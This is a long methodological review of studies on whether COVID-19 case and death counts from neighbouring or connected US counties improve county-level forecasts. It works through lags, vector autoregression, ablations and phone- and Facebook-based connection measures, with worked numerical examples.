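Comparisons between adjacent counties are more relevant to a forecaster. In the metropolitan group, a county's cases peaked 22 to 26 days before or after the average peak date of its neighbors. In the rural group, the difference was 28 to 32 days. These gaps are longer than a 14-day forecast horizon, but they don't show which county peaked first. Some of them must also be noise, because a county whose cases stay level all summer can have its highest count on almost any day.

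*Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales* (Pandey, Zhong and Rennert, 2025) estimated when the first wave began in each South Carolina county by working backward from the peak in hospital admissions with a standard epidemic model. The wave tended to start earlier in more populous counties, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between population and start date. It also tended to start later in counties with weaker travel links to Greenville County, where the researchers assumed it began. The correlation between weaker links and later start dates was 0.40 using commuting data and 0.66 using a formula that predicts travel from population and distance.

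Part of this result probably comes from the method, which assumes that an outbreak takes longer to grow to a larger peak. If a large and a small county peak on the same day and at the same level per resident, the large one therefore gets the earlier start date. The travel formula also depends on population, which may be why it fits better than actual commuting.

*Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics* (Pullano, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2025) provides more convincing evidence that travel affected arrival times. The researchers recorded the day each county reached ten cases, after adjusting for underreporting, and simulated the spread of the virus between counties. A simulation based on trips recorded by mobile phones predicted the arrival dates in March 2020 better than one with random links. After that, the two simulations did about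 equally well, which the researchers attribute to local growth overtaking imported cases. Travel-related lags were therefore most informative in the first weeks, when forecasters had the least data to estimate them.

### Similarity in the same week

McMahon, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial correlations in geographical spreading of COVID-19 in the United States*, measured how the correlation between counties' weekly changes in cases per resident varied with distance across 2,411 counties. The correlation fell as distance increased. They compared counties only within the same week, so this doesn't by itself show a lag between outbreaks.

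In the week of May 1, 2020, changes in urban counties, defined as those with more than 250,000 residents, were correlated up to a distance of roughly 300 km. Changes in rural counties were practically uncorrelated, even when the counties were close together. By January 2021 this difference between urban and rural counties had disappeared, and correlations extended to about 800 km.

McMahon and colleagues offer two explanations for the urban pattern in May. People may have carried the virus between cities by car while air travel was severely limited, or city life may have made outbreaks develop independently in similar ways. They favor car travel because the correlation ended at around 300 km. But nearby cities tend to share weather and state policy, which could also explain a correlation that ends at that distance.

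The lack of correlation between rural counties is also hard to interpret. If a county of 14,000 people has two cases one week and five the next, the change is mostly chance, and this randomness pushes correlations toward zero. McMahon and colleagues left out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents for this reason, but counties somewhat above that cutoff have the same problem. As rural case numbers grew in late 2020, correlations would have risen even if the real connections between counties had stayed the same. A rural county that reliably followed a city by two weeks could also show little same-week correlation, even though it would be ideal for a forecast based on lags.

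Some county data contain no information about timing. *A framework for modeling county-level COVID-19 transmission* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined the cases from March to September 2020 into one figure for each of 3,142 counties. A model that allowed for similarity between nearby counties explained 68% of the variation in transformed case rates, compared with 48% for ordinary regression. Neighboring counties therefore had similar rates, but the combined figures don't show which had its outbreak first.

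*Kuramoto Phase Synchronization in Regional Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) compares where 400 European districts were in the cycle of rising and falling cases. The phase-locking value, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.896 for neighboring districts and 0.803 for others. It measures how steady the gap between two districts is, so districts that are always ten days apart would score 1. Another measure, of how closely all the districts were aligned at any moment, averaged about 0.87 out of 1, which suggests that the waves were mostly national. Alignment fell in late 2021 and early 2022, around the times when new variants replaced old ones.

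### Lags in the Delta and Omicron waves

McMahon, Havlin and Gallos (2022) provide the most direct US evidence on lags in *The effect of cities and distance on COVID-19 spreading*. They calculated cross-correlations between weekly changes in cases in 978 counties, using 20-week moving windows and shifts of up to five weeks in each direction. Until about March 2021, they found no significant lagged correlations. From July 2021, when Delta was spreading, populous counties tended to lead less populous ones by one or two weeks, almost regardless of distance.

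Some counties' outbreaks may still have lagged others in 2020, even though the correlations show no lag, because they are averages over counties grouped by population across the whole country. If Atlanta led the counties around it by two weeks, that lag could easily disappear among thousands of pairs like Atlanta and a small county in Montana. The analysis also leaves out counties with 50,000 or fewer residents, which make up over two-thirds of all counties and include most of the ones that people would call rural.

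The estimated lead of one or two weeks may also be too long. By the study's criterion, one county leads another if the lagged correlation is significantly stronger than the unlagged one. But McMahon and colleagues report that correlations generally weakened as the lag grew, and that from November 2021 to April 2022 same-week correlations above 0.9 linked almost all of the counties into one cluster. If correlations were usually strongest with no lag, populous counties were ahead more often than behind, but typically by less than a week, which is too short for weekly data to measure.

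The Omicron wave seems to have reached different regions within days of each other. In *Spatiotemporal Patterns of the Omicron Wave of COVID-19 in the United States*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) searched for groups of counties with unusually high case numbers between December 2021 and February 2022. The earliest major cluster, near the border of New York and Massachusetts, began on December 26, and clusters in the Southwest and Southeast began on December 31. These dates mark when a region's cases became unusually high, not when Omicron arrived there.

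Zhang and colleagues also calculated an index of how unevenly cases were distributed relative to population. The index fell rapidly in early December, which they interpret as a sign of how fast Omicron spread. That interpretation is doubtful because most US cases were still Delta at the time.

Wastewater data from Ontario, Canada, suggest that lags between regions became shorter over time. *Bayesian Spatio-temporal Modeling of Multi-Site Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2026) fits a shared epidemic curve to the province's regions and shifts it earlier or later for each one. The typical size of these shifts was 1.19 weeks in the first year of Omicron, with a 90% interval from 0.80 to 1.64. In a later Omicron period it was 0.35 weeks, or two to three days, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80.

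### Transmission, shared causes and slow reporting

If cases in county B start to rise ten days after cases in county A, cross-correlation gives a lag of ten days whatever the cause. Commuters from county A may have brought the virus with them. Schools may have reopened ten days later in county B and started an outbreak that had nothing to do with county A. Or infections may have risen on the same day in both counties, but county B's laboratory took ten days longer to report them.

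COVID-19 cases cluster in space both because neighboring areas have similar risk factors and because the disease spreads between them, according to *Key epidemiological indicators and spatial autocorrelation patterns across five waves of COVID-19*, a study of Catalonia. Shared causes can also affect when waves happen. *Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity* attributes the rhythm of COVID-19 waves to the seasons and the gradual loss of immunity. If the weather turns cold in one region two weeks before another, their waves could be two weeks apart without anyone traveling between them.

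Several separate introductions of the virus can look like one wave moving across a map. According to *Quantifying the spatiotemporal dynamics of the first two epidemic waves*, the second major US wave spread faster than the first, possibly because the virus entered in several places. If so, some counties that appeared to catch the virus from counties hit earlier may have had outbreaks that started separately.

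Some evidence suggests that reporting was slower in rural counties. *Spatial-temporal differences of COVID-19 vaccinations in the U.S* finds that case rates best matched death rates 14 days later in urban counties, but only seven days later in rural ones. Perhaps rural patients tested positive about a week later in their illness. If so, rural case curves would run about a week behind urban ones even if people had become infected at the same time. But the evidence is thin, because using these lags instead of none raised the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.70 in urban counties and from 0.63 to 0.65 in rural ones.

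Wastewater data can help rule out slow reporting as the cause of a lag, since wastewater contains the virus whether or not anyone takes a test. *Tracking Emergence and Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* reports that Omicron overtook Delta about 9.8 days later in four small, outlying communities in Alberta, Canada, than in the others studied. A later arrival of Omicron explains this lag more easily than a shared cause such as a cold spell or a school reopening, which should increase both variants and so wouldn't obviously change which was more common. Omicron rose early in Banff, a small resort town with many visitors, as well as in Calgary and Edmonton, which suggests that travel mattered more than size.

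The lag depended on the threshold, however. Calgary, Edmonton, Banff and Fort McMurray reached 10% Omicron about 10.9 days before the other communities, but reached 90% only about five days before them, and the five-day gap could be due to chance. A forecaster who waited until Omicron was dominant in the cities would therefore have seen a much shorter lag.

Viral genomes are the best evidence for transmission. In *Fine-scale patterns of SARS-CoV-2 spread from identical pathogen sequences*, Tran-Kiem, Paredes and colleagues (2025) analyzed 114,298 genomes collected in Washington State between March 2021 and December 2022. They expect about 64% of infected people to carry a virus with the same genome as the person who infected them, so two people with identical viruses are probably close together in a chain of infections. For each pair of counties, they compared the number of pairs of identical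 genomes with the number expected given how much sequencing each county did.

Identical viruses were most common within a county, less common between adjacent counties and least common between counties that don't touch. The association was no longer significant beyond about 177 km. Identical viruses are better evidence of spread between counties than similar epidemic curves, which can also result from similar weather or policy.

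In every wave, when identical viral genomes appeared on both sides of the Cascade Range, they usually appeared first on the western side, which includes Seattle. Tran-Kiem and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the comparison using the dates when symptoms began, so slower testing in the east is unlikely to explain it. They did not estimate how many days the eastern outbreaks lagged or how much of the growth in those outbreaks came from western infections. A few imported cases might start an outbreak that then grows for local reasons.

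The virus sometimes reaches a distant county before a nearer one. Mason and Franklin counties are on opposite sides of the Cascades, so a map alone would give a forecaster no reason to connect them, but they had about 13 times as many pairs of identical virus sequences as expected. The excess came from postcodes with state prisons, and the prison in Mason County is a transfer hub.

A lag between counties can help forecast reported cases whatever its cause, as long as the lag persists. A lag caused by slow reporting disappears when the laboratory catches up, and one caused by school calendars may reverse the next term. Commuting patterns are more stable, but a lag that depends on them can still shrink once the virus is circulating everywhere. If outbreaks in US counties became as closely aligned in time as those in Ontario's regions did, an outbreak in a neighboring county would give only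 two or three days' warning.

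## Do earlier counts from bordering counties improve a forecast?

A warning of two or three days is too short for most forecasts. How much warning a forecaster needs depends on how far ahead they are forecasting and how long counties take to report.

### How long the lag must be

Suppose county B's outbreak follows county A's by ten days, and each county's counts take three days to become complete. On June 1, a forecaster has complete counts up to May 29. To forecast county B on a given date, the forecaster looks up county A's count from ten days earlier, if it exists yet:

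| Date to forecast in county B | Matching date in county A | Complete by June 1? |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | May 25 | yes |
| June 8 | May 29 | yes |
| June 9 | May 30 | no |
| June 15 | June 5 | no |

June 8 is the last date that works because the seven-day horizon plus the three-day reporting delay equals the ten-day lag. In general, a bordering county's past counts help directly only if the lag is at least as long as the horizon plus the reporting delay.

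If the lag is shorter than the forecast horizon, the forecaster has to predict the neighbor's count too. With a 10-day lag, forecasting county B for June 15 requires a prediction for county A on June 5, seven days after its last complete count. Using only county B's own counts would require predicting 17 days ahead, so county A still helps, provided that county B keeps following it.

A 14-day forecast with the same delay needs a lag of 17 days. In the Delta wave, populous counties led less populous ones by one or two weeks at most, and probably by less, so a bordering county's cases will rarely be early enough to forecast cases two weeks ahead.

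A bordering county's cases can give more warning of deaths than of new cases, because deaths come later. Zhu, Bukharin and colleagues (2020), in *High-resolution Spatio-temporal Model for County-level COVID-19 Activity*, put the delay between new cases and deaths at two weeks to a month. If the delay is 14 days and county A leads county B by seven, county A's cases come 21 days before county B's deaths. That is early enough for a 14-day forecast, which needs 17 days. County B's own cases come only 14 days before its deaths, which is too late for a 14-day forecast but early enough for a seven-day forecast, which needs ten. So if a neighbor's cases do help to forecast deaths, they should help more at 14 days than at seven.

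### Four ways to forecast a county's deaths

Altieri and colleagues built several forecasts of cumulative deaths, four of which bear on this question. The simplest fits a straight line to a county's last few daily totals and extends it, using no data from other counties. If a county's totals on four successive days are 40, 42, 44 and 46 deaths, the forecast for a week later is 60.

The pooled exponential fit uses one equation for all counties:

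expected deaths_t = exp[β₀ + β₁ log(deaths_{t−1} + 1)]

Every county has the same β₀ and β₁. To forecast more than one day ahead, the forecaster puts the prediction for tomorrow back into the equation to get the day after, and so on. With the invented values β₀ = 0.15 and β₁ = 0.98, deaths grow by about 22% a day in a county with 10 deaths, 7% in one with 100, and 1.3% in one with 1,000. The equation can therefore describe outbreaks that slow down as they get larger, but it gives the same forecast to any two counties with the same total, even if one recorded its 50th death yesterday and the other has been at 50 for a month.

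The expanded fit adds the county's own cases, and the cases and deaths of the counties that border it:

expected deaths_t = exp[β₀ + β₁ log(deaths_{t−1} + 1) + β₂ log(cases_{t−k} + 1) + β₃ log(neighbor deaths_{t−k} + 1) + β₄ log(neighbor cases_{t−k} + 1)]

Here k is the forecast horizon in days, and the neighbor terms are totals over all bordering counties. The preprint's equation repeats the term for neighboring cases, but its text includes both neighboring cases and deaths, so the equation above has one term for each.

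The subscript k keeps the neighbors' counts within the timing condition, apart from any reporting delay. For a 14-day forecast made on May 1, the prediction for May 15 uses the neighbors' totals on May 1, which the forecaster already has. But the same 14-day lag applies to every earlier day in the forecast, so the prediction for May 2 uses the neighbors' totals on April 18 and leaves out 13 days of newer data.

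The neighbor terms are also fairly crude. A total of 1,000 cases counts the same whether the neighbors recorded most of them last week or two months ago, although only the recent ones suggest that an outbreak is on its way. Because the equation adds all the neighbors' cases together, one very large county can outweigh the rest.

Finally, Altieri and colleagues combined the linear and expanded fits in a weighted average. Each fit's weight is proportional to exp(−E), where E is a sum of its recent errors in which the latest errors count most. If E is 1 for the linear fit and 2 for the expanded fit, the weights are 73% and 27%. If the linear fit then predicts 60 deaths and the expanded fit predicts 70, the combination predicts about 63. The weights can shift toward the expanded fit while deaths are accelerating and back toward the linear fit once they slow.

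### Why the errors do not isolate the neighbors

For each day, Altieri and colleagues averaged the percentage errors across counties. These are the medians of the daily averages:

| Forecast | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled exponential | 28.65% | 62.45% |
| Expanded | 18.52% | 31.18% |
| Single-county linear | 18.60% | 33.16% |
| Combination | 15.14% | 26.45% |

The expanded fit reduced the error by about a third at seven days and by half at 14 days, compared with the pooled fit. It added the county's own cases as well as data from neighboring counties, so the improvement can't be credited to the neighbors alone. A county's own cases help predict its deaths, and they also correct some of the pooled fit's main weakness. If two counties have 50 deaths each but one has many more cases, that county's outbreak is probably at an earlier stage and more deaths are likely to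 follow. The table doesn't include a version with own cases but no neighbors, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

The linear fit is a further reason for doubt. It used no data from neighbors and no case counts, but its median error was only 0.08 percentage points higher than the expanded fit's at seven days and about two points higher at 14. The gap could be larger at 14 days because neighbors' counts help more at longer horizons, because the county's own case counts do, or because a straight line becomes a worse approximation the further it is extended.

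The linear fit has smaller errors than the expanded one when errors are measured in deaths, which gives the largest outbreaks the most weight. So the additional terms didn't make the expanded fit better than the linear one where most people were dying.

The expanded fit's errors on its worst days were also much larger than its medians suggest. This is partly because it feeds its own predictions back into an exponential equation, so an error on the first day grows over the next 13. A sudden jump in recorded deaths, such as New York's in April, is enough to cause that first error. A straight line also overshoots after a jump, but its error doesn't compound.

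The combination had the lowest error of the four, about a fifth below the linear fit's at both horizons. This may have little to do with neighbors either. Straight lines tend to predict too few deaths while an outbreak accelerates, and exponential curves tend to predict too many once it slows. If 100 deaths occur and the two forecasts are 90 and 115, their plain average of 102.5 is closer than either forecast. Combining the linear fit with an exponential fit that had no neighbor terms might have worked about as well.

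### Neighbors as signals, distant counties as templates

Data from other counties can improve a forecast in two ways. If cases rise in a bordering county this week, a model can raise its forecast for the county next door. A model can also use a distant county whose outbreak began earlier to estimate how fast deaths usually grow after the tenth death, or when growth tends to slow.

Changing another county's latest count while holding the fitted coefficients fixed shows how a model uses that county. A rise in the neighbors' cases changes the forecast in the expanded fit but not in the pooled fit, where other counties affect the forecast only through the coefficients that all counties share.

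The timing condition applies only to signals. A template can be two months ahead, and a longer lead is often better because it shows more of the outbreak's course. No one has to travel between the two counties, but their outbreaks must develop in similar ways. This becomes doubtful when the earlier outbreak took place before widespread testing or under different restrictions. For example, King County's deaths in March 2020 may be a poor guide to a rural county's deaths in July.

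If the gains from county data come mainly from templates, they show that having many outbreaks to learn from is useful, but they are not evidence that forecasters can exploit the lag in spread from one county to the next.

The model of Wang and colleagues falls somewhere in between. In simplified form, it is

g(expected new cases) = β₀(location) + β₁(location) × log(active infections yesterday) + other terms,

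where g is a transformation such as the logarithm. The other terms cover the share of residents who are still susceptible, control measures and the county's characteristics. The active infections are the county's own, so a surge next door doesn't enter the equation directly. But β₀ and β₁ vary smoothly over the map, and nearby counties therefore help to determine each other's coefficients. If infections start to spread faster across northern Georgia, the model will raise its estimate of transmission for a county in the middle of the region, including one that has not yet had many cases. That is closer to a local template than to a signal.

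### Vector autoregression

Vector autoregression is the standard method for using several series to forecast one another. An ordinary autoregression predicts a county's cases from its own past cases. Vector autoregression adds the past cases of other counties, and has one such equation for each county. Take two invented counties:

A_t = 5 + 0.9 A_{t−1}

B_t = 10 + 0.6 B_{t−1} + 0.3 A_{t−1}

If county A has 200 cases today and county B has 100, the forecast for county B tomorrow is 10 + 60 + 60 = 130. The forecast for the day after requires tomorrow's count for county A, which isn't available yet, so the forecaster uses the first equation's forecast of 185. This gives 10 + 78 + 55.5, or about 144 cases in county B. If county A actually records 285 cases tomorrow, the forecast for county B would have been about 174 with the correct count. Vector autoregression thus avoids the timing condition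 by forecasting the neighboring counties as well, but errors in those forecasts carry over into the forecast for county B.

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of counties and past days. With n counties and p past days, each county's equation has n × p coefficients and a constant. Excluding the constants, a model with two counties and one past day has four coefficients in total, while one with seven counties and eight past days has 392.

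Shang, Galow and Galow (2021), in *Regional forecasting of COVID-19 caseload by non-parametric regression*, used this method on the daily cases of seven counties in and around New York City. They preferred local data partly because agencies and countries classified cases differently, and few other modelers give consistency as a reason. For each county, they started with the logarithm of cases in all seven counties one, two and three days earlier. They then dropped terms one by one until removing another would have worsened the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra terms.

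The equation for Manhattan kept ten of the 21 terms, eight of them from other counties. This is some evidence that neighbors' counts help, because the criterion keeps an irrelevant term about 16% of the time and so would keep only about three of the 18 neighbor terms if all were irrelevant. But that calculation assumes well-behaved data, and daily case counts aren't well behaved. For example, they rise and fall with the day of the week. The equation has no weekday term, so the neighbors' recent counts may partly serve as a substitute for one.

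The coefficients are hard to interpret as transmission. Those for Manhattan's own past cases add up to 0.71, while those for the other six counties add up to 0.12, because several are negative. The coefficient for Brooklyn two days earlier is −0.27, so 10% more cases in Brooklyn would lower the forecast for Manhattan by about 2.5%, even though infections in Brooklyn don't protect people in Manhattan. The counties' curves were so similar that the regression could not separate their effects, and it offset large positive coefficients with negative ones.

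The lags are also too short to reflect transmission between counties. Kitaoka and Takahashi (2022), in *Improved prediction of new COVID-19 cases using a simple vector autoregressive model*, cite an average of 5.2 days between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect. Someone who tested positive in the Bronx yesterday therefore probably did not infect someone whose case Manhattan reports today. More likely, both caught the virus in the same wave.

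Shang and colleagues fitted their model on data up to July 23, 2020, and tested it until October 9. The average error ranged from 22 cases a day in Nassau County to 89 in Queens, and did not increase over the 11 weeks. They describe the results as one-step-ahead predictions, which would mean that the model received each new day's cases before predicting the next day's. Level errors would be expected in that case, but remarkable if all the forecasts had been made on July 23. Shang and colleagues don't compare the model with a baseline, such as repeating the previous day's count, or with a version that leaves out neighboring counties.

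A year later, Kitaoka and Takahashi studied the same seven counties again and added the comparison with other models that had been missing. They used eight days of past cases instead of three. One statistical criterion favored three days and another favored eight, and they chose eight because it roughly matches the 5.2 days between successive infections plus about three days for a test result. Those delays are a better reason for choosing a lag than a close fit is, but the eight-day lag also limits how much neighboring counties' counts can contribute. In a four-week forecast, the equations directly use actual counts from other counties only for the first eight days. After that, they use only the model's own predictions for all seven counties.

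Three four-week forecasts made with vector autoregression, starting on June 28, July 5 and July 12, 2021, were compared with those of 11 models from CDC files. The 11 included the Forecast Hub's ensemble and a random walk, which is close to a baseline. Vector autoregression was much more accurate than the other models in Manhattan, the Bronx, Brooklyn, Queens and Nassau County, and about as accurate as they were in Rockland and Westchester counties.

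There are several reasons to doubt this result. The Hub collected county forecasts of weekly cases, whereas Kitaoka and Takahashi forecast daily cases. They say they compared the forecasts on four Saturdays and don't mention adding up their daily forecasts into weekly totals. If they didn't, their errors would look about seven times smaller than they should. They also made their forecasts after the outcomes were known, while the other teams had to submit theirs in advance. Finally, they chose to model case counts instead of their logarithms because logarithms predicted poorly in the central counties, so they used the test results to choose the model.

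The percentage errors ranged from 13% to 39% in the five counties where the model did best, but in the forecast from June 28 they were 230% in Rockland County and 200% in Westchester County. Kitaoka and Takahashi point out that these two counties had fewer infections, so a given error is larger in percentage terms. This can't be the whole explanation, because Westchester's error of 62 cases a day was also the largest of the seven in absolute terms. Using a linear model of case counts may be part of the cause, since an ordinary fluctuation in Brooklyn can be large compared with all the cases in a smaller county. Including neighbors' counts may then make a forecast worse.

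Kitaoka and Takahashi attribute their model's accuracy to the other counties' data, which they think capture infections that people without symptoms carry across county lines. But they didn't test the obvious alternative, seven separate autoregressions that each use only one county's past data. These separate models might have worked just as well for a few weeks in the summer of 2021, when cases were rising in all seven counties.

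### What happened when modelers removed the neighbors

Zhu and colleagues ran a nationwide ablation, a test that removes one part of a model to see how much worse it gets. Their vector autoregression predicts weekly cases and deaths in 3,144 counties from the previous two weeks of data. In the model, past cases affect future cases and deaths, while past deaths affect only future deaths. The model also includes Google mobility data, population and the share of residents over 65.

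Linking every county to every other would have taken 79 million coefficients, far too many for the data. Zhu and colleagues therefore allowed links only between bordering counties and between any county and ten large metropolitan hubs, such as Chicago, Atlanta and Miami. This left fewer than 80,000 coefficients. They then compared the model with a version in which each county depended only on its own past. The table gives the average error in weekly deaths per county:

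| | With other counties | Without other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period, March 2020 to January 2021 | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| First peak, April 2020 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Second peak, December 2020 | 2.96 | 3.24 |
| Eight states with the most deaths | 10.35 | 14.19 |

Removing the other counties from the model increased the error by 22% over the whole period. Zhu and colleagues report 18% because they divide by the larger error. The removal tripled the error in the first peak but raised it by only 9% in the second. This fits the evidence that travel between counties mattered most in the first weeks, before local growth became dominant.

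Zhu and colleagues measured these errors on the same data they had used to fit the model. More coefficients generally help a model fit past data, even if they don't improve its forecasts, and 80,000 coefficients amount to about 25 per county for less than a year of weekly counts. They penalized large coefficients, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. They also forecast deaths one week ahead from October 2020, and found the model competitive with four state-level models when they added up its county forecasts by state. But that comparison doesn't show how much the counts from bordering counties contributed.

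Removing the mobility data raised the average error to 5.73 deaths, which casts doubt on all of the ablations. The country had recorded just under 400,000 deaths by mid-January 2021, or about three per county per week, so a forecast of zero deaths for every county and week would have had an average error of only about three. A reduced model that does worse than this on data it has already used must have fitted very badly. The version without other counties may also have fitted somewhat badly, in which case the gap between 1.63 and 1.99 is partly an artifact of poor fitting.

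The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of the bordering counties from that of the hubs, because it removed both. The hubs' coefficients are as puzzling as those for Manhattan. Northern hubs such as Chicago and New York mostly had negative coefficients, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as better control of the virus. A simpler explanation is timing. Deaths in New York fell through the early summer of 2020 while they rose in much of the South, and a regression will produce a negative coefficient from that pattern even if neither region affected the other.

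Szabo (2020), in *US County Level COVID-19 Forecasting*, tested neighbors on weeks that the model had not yet used. The starting point is a standard epidemic model, known as SEIR, that moves residents from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered. Szabo added a small daily inflow of exposed and infected people, in proportion to the average share of residents with confirmed infections in counties within one degree of latitude and longitude. Across the 1,250 most populous counties, the average error fell in each of the three weeks:

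| | Standard model | With nearby counties |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 63.42 | 28.48 |
| Week 2 | 128.23 | 78.90 |
| Week 3 | 165.26 | 39.71 |

These are by far the largest gains from neighbor data in this group of studies, and they seem too large for such a small change to the model. If 0.5% of residents in nearby counties have had confirmed infections, the added term is 0.0005 × 0.005, or 2.5 per million residents a day. In a county of 200,000, that is half a person a day in each of the two groups. It is hard to see how this could remove three-quarters of the error in the third week. The modified model also changes the number of susceptible residents by a fixed amount each day, regardless of the neighbors, so the neighbor term isn't the only difference between the two versions. Its error halves between the second and third weeks, although forecasts normally get worse with time. Szabo didn't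 tune the size of the neighbor term and says a real test would need more data and a stronger benchmark.

To measure what bordering counties add, a modeler would have to compare forecasts made with and without their counts. Both versions would need to include the county's own cases and deaths and forecast later weeks using only the counts available at the time. It would also help to run a third version that replaces the bordering counties with distant ones of similar size. If that improved the forecasts just as much, the gain would come from following the national trend, not from the bordering counties. Because most lags were so short, bordering counties probably add little to forecasts of cases a week or more ahead. They are more likely to help forecast deaths two weeks ahead, since a neighbor's cases can come early enough to be useful when the county's own may not.

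## Which counties should count as connected?

A shared border is a crude guide to where a county's infections come from. A mountain range can separate two bordering counties, and an airport can connect counties thousands of kilometers apart. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Kapoor, Ben and colleagues, 2020) uses Google's phone location data to map travel into King County, Washington, whose airport connects it directly to distant counties. When people stopped flying in the spring of 2020, travel from distant counties fell by nearly 100%, compared with 64% from neighboring Snohomish County. Connections between counties can therefore change during an epidemic, which a map of shared borders would not show.

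Forecasters can connect counties based on shared borders, an assumed amount of travel between them, measured travel or social ties, or links that a model learns from case counts.

### Travel assumed from population and distance

Doe, Seekins and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive County Level COVID-19 Forecast Models*, connected every US county to every other with a simple formula:

flow between two counties = smaller population / (distance × resistance)

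The resistance is one number for the whole country, and a higher value means less travel. Doe and colleagues added these flows to an SEIR model. For the infected group in county i, the equation is

daily change in infected_i = Σ flow_ij × (infected share_j − infected share_i) + σ × exposed_i − γ × infected_i,

where the sum runs over all other counties j, σ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. The susceptible, exposed and recovered groups have the same travel term. Equal numbers of people travel in each direction, so travel changes the mix of groups in a county but not its population.

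Here are the flows between three invented counties. County A has 1,000,000 residents, county B has 200,000 and county C has 20,000, and the resistance is 1:

| Counties | Smaller population | Distance | People per day, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200,000 | 50 km | 4,000 |
| A and C | 20,000 | 80 km | 250 |
| B and C | 20,000 | 40 km | 500 |

Suppose that 1% of county A's residents are infected, 0.1% of county B's and none of county C's. If 250 people a day travel to county C from county A and 500 from county B, county C receives 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 infected people a day from county A and 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 from county B. County A sends five times as many infected people even though it sends half as many travelers. A forecaster who looked only at county B, county C's nearest neighbor, would miss most of the risk.

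Oddly, the formula counts only the smaller population, so county A's flow to county C would stay at 250 even if A grew to ten million residents. Flow also falls too slowly with distance. If counties were similar in size and evenly spread, the number of counties at a given distance would rise as fast as the flow to each one fell. A county would then exchange as many people with all the counties 1,000 to 1,100 km away as with all those 100 to 200 km away, which is implausible for commuters. The model also moves infected people permanently, whereas real commuters go home at night and can infect someone in county C without reducing the number of infected residents in county A.

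Doe and colleagues ran this model 1,024 times with varying settings and used the simulated epidemics to train a neural network that other researchers had designed for influenza. The network's county forecasts for May 18 to 31, 2020 had a mean squared error 106 to 175 times that of a benchmark that assumed no new cases. This is little evidence for or against the travel formula, because Doe and colleagues didn't train a version on epidemics simulated without travel. The network may have failed because the simulated epidemics differed too much from the real one.

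Their other forecaster, CLEIR-Net, did better. It does not include flows between counties. It learns a pattern from the national case count and converts it into a forecast for each county, using the county's location, population and density. An average of 20 versions had a mean squared error 35% lower than the no-change benchmark. Doe and colleagues report that it did best in large, connected places and worst in small or isolated ones. Among states, New York had the best results, followed by four other northeastern states. Doe and colleagues name Hawaii and Montana as examples of poor results.

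Connection probably doesn't explain this ranking. The worst forecast was for South Carolina, which is neither small nor isolated, and Doe and colleagues list Montana as the median state. The five states with the best forecasts were all beginning to flatten their curves, while cases were accelerating in Arkansas and Wisconsin, which had two of the five worst. A model that follows the national count will do well where the local outbreak resembles the national one, and in spring 2020 the Northeast accounted for much of the national count.

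Training the model to minimize squared error also favored large counties. In a seven-day test, squared error fell by 58% compared with the benchmark, but squared logarithmic error, which penalizes a given percentage miss about equally in large and small counties, rose from 0.04 to 1.15.

### Phone trips and Facebook friendships

*Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* (Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein, 2021) compares two measures of connection between counties. One is the probability that a Facebook user in one county is friends with a user in the other. The other is based on trips between counties, which the company SafeGraph recorded from about 45 million mobile devices. For each county, Vahedi and colleagues averaged recent case rates in the counties connected to it, giving more weight to stronger connections. They put this average into a model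 made of many small decision trees, along with the county's own past cases, temperatures and demographics.

Another version used no data from other counties. Over 14 forecast dates from October 2020 to January 2021, its average error for cases one week ahead was 69.6 per county. The average error was 64.3 for the Facebook version, which is 8% lower, and 64.9 for the phone version, which is 7% lower. A third version with more phone data reduced the average error by 5% but increased the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, from 338 to 345.

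These gains may not come entirely from the connections, because the connected versions also used data on movement within each county. Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues (2021), in *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, tested such data without connections between counties. They predicted total cases over the next two weeks in 531 counties, with and without the number of driving routes requested from Apple Maps. The driving data improved the fit up to July 2020, but from August the average error was 605 cases with them and 597 without. They suggest that movement mattered more before people learned to protect themselves, for example with masks. Their result makes it somewhat more likely that the connections produced the gains in the other study, although the data and the forecast horizon were different.

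Vahedi and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the Forecast Hub's baseline and ensemble. The table shows the average change in error, where a positive number means that their model did better:

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook version against baseline | −3.6% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| Phone version against baseline | −6.7% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 20.2% |
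| Facebook version against ensemble | −16.3% | −6.4% | −0.1% | 4.6% |
| Phone version against ensemble | −19.4% | −8.3% | 1.6% | 6.3% |

The ensemble clearly outperformed the model built around connections at one and two weeks, the horizons where a neighbor's cases should be most useful. Yet the 32 models in the ensemble mostly did not use connections. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024) reports that few models in the Hub used spatial information, possibly because of the extra computation.

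The advantage at four weeks is less impressive than it looks. The ensemble performed poorly at that horizon, and the Hub later dropped four-week case forecasts. Vahedi and colleagues also chose their type of model by testing five candidates on the same 14 weeks, whereas the teams in the Hub had to forecast weeks that hadn't happened yet. They compared versions with and without connections only at one week, so the gain at four weeks might come from the temperatures, the demographics or the way the trees handle a county's own past cases.

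It isn't clear which measure is better. The Facebook version forecast better one and two weeks ahead and the phone version three and four weeks ahead, but the differences are small. Phone data reflect the drop in trips when people stay at home, which Facebook friendships don't. But phone data can become unavailable. In April 2021, SafeGraph stopped publishing the dataset that Vahedi and colleagues used.

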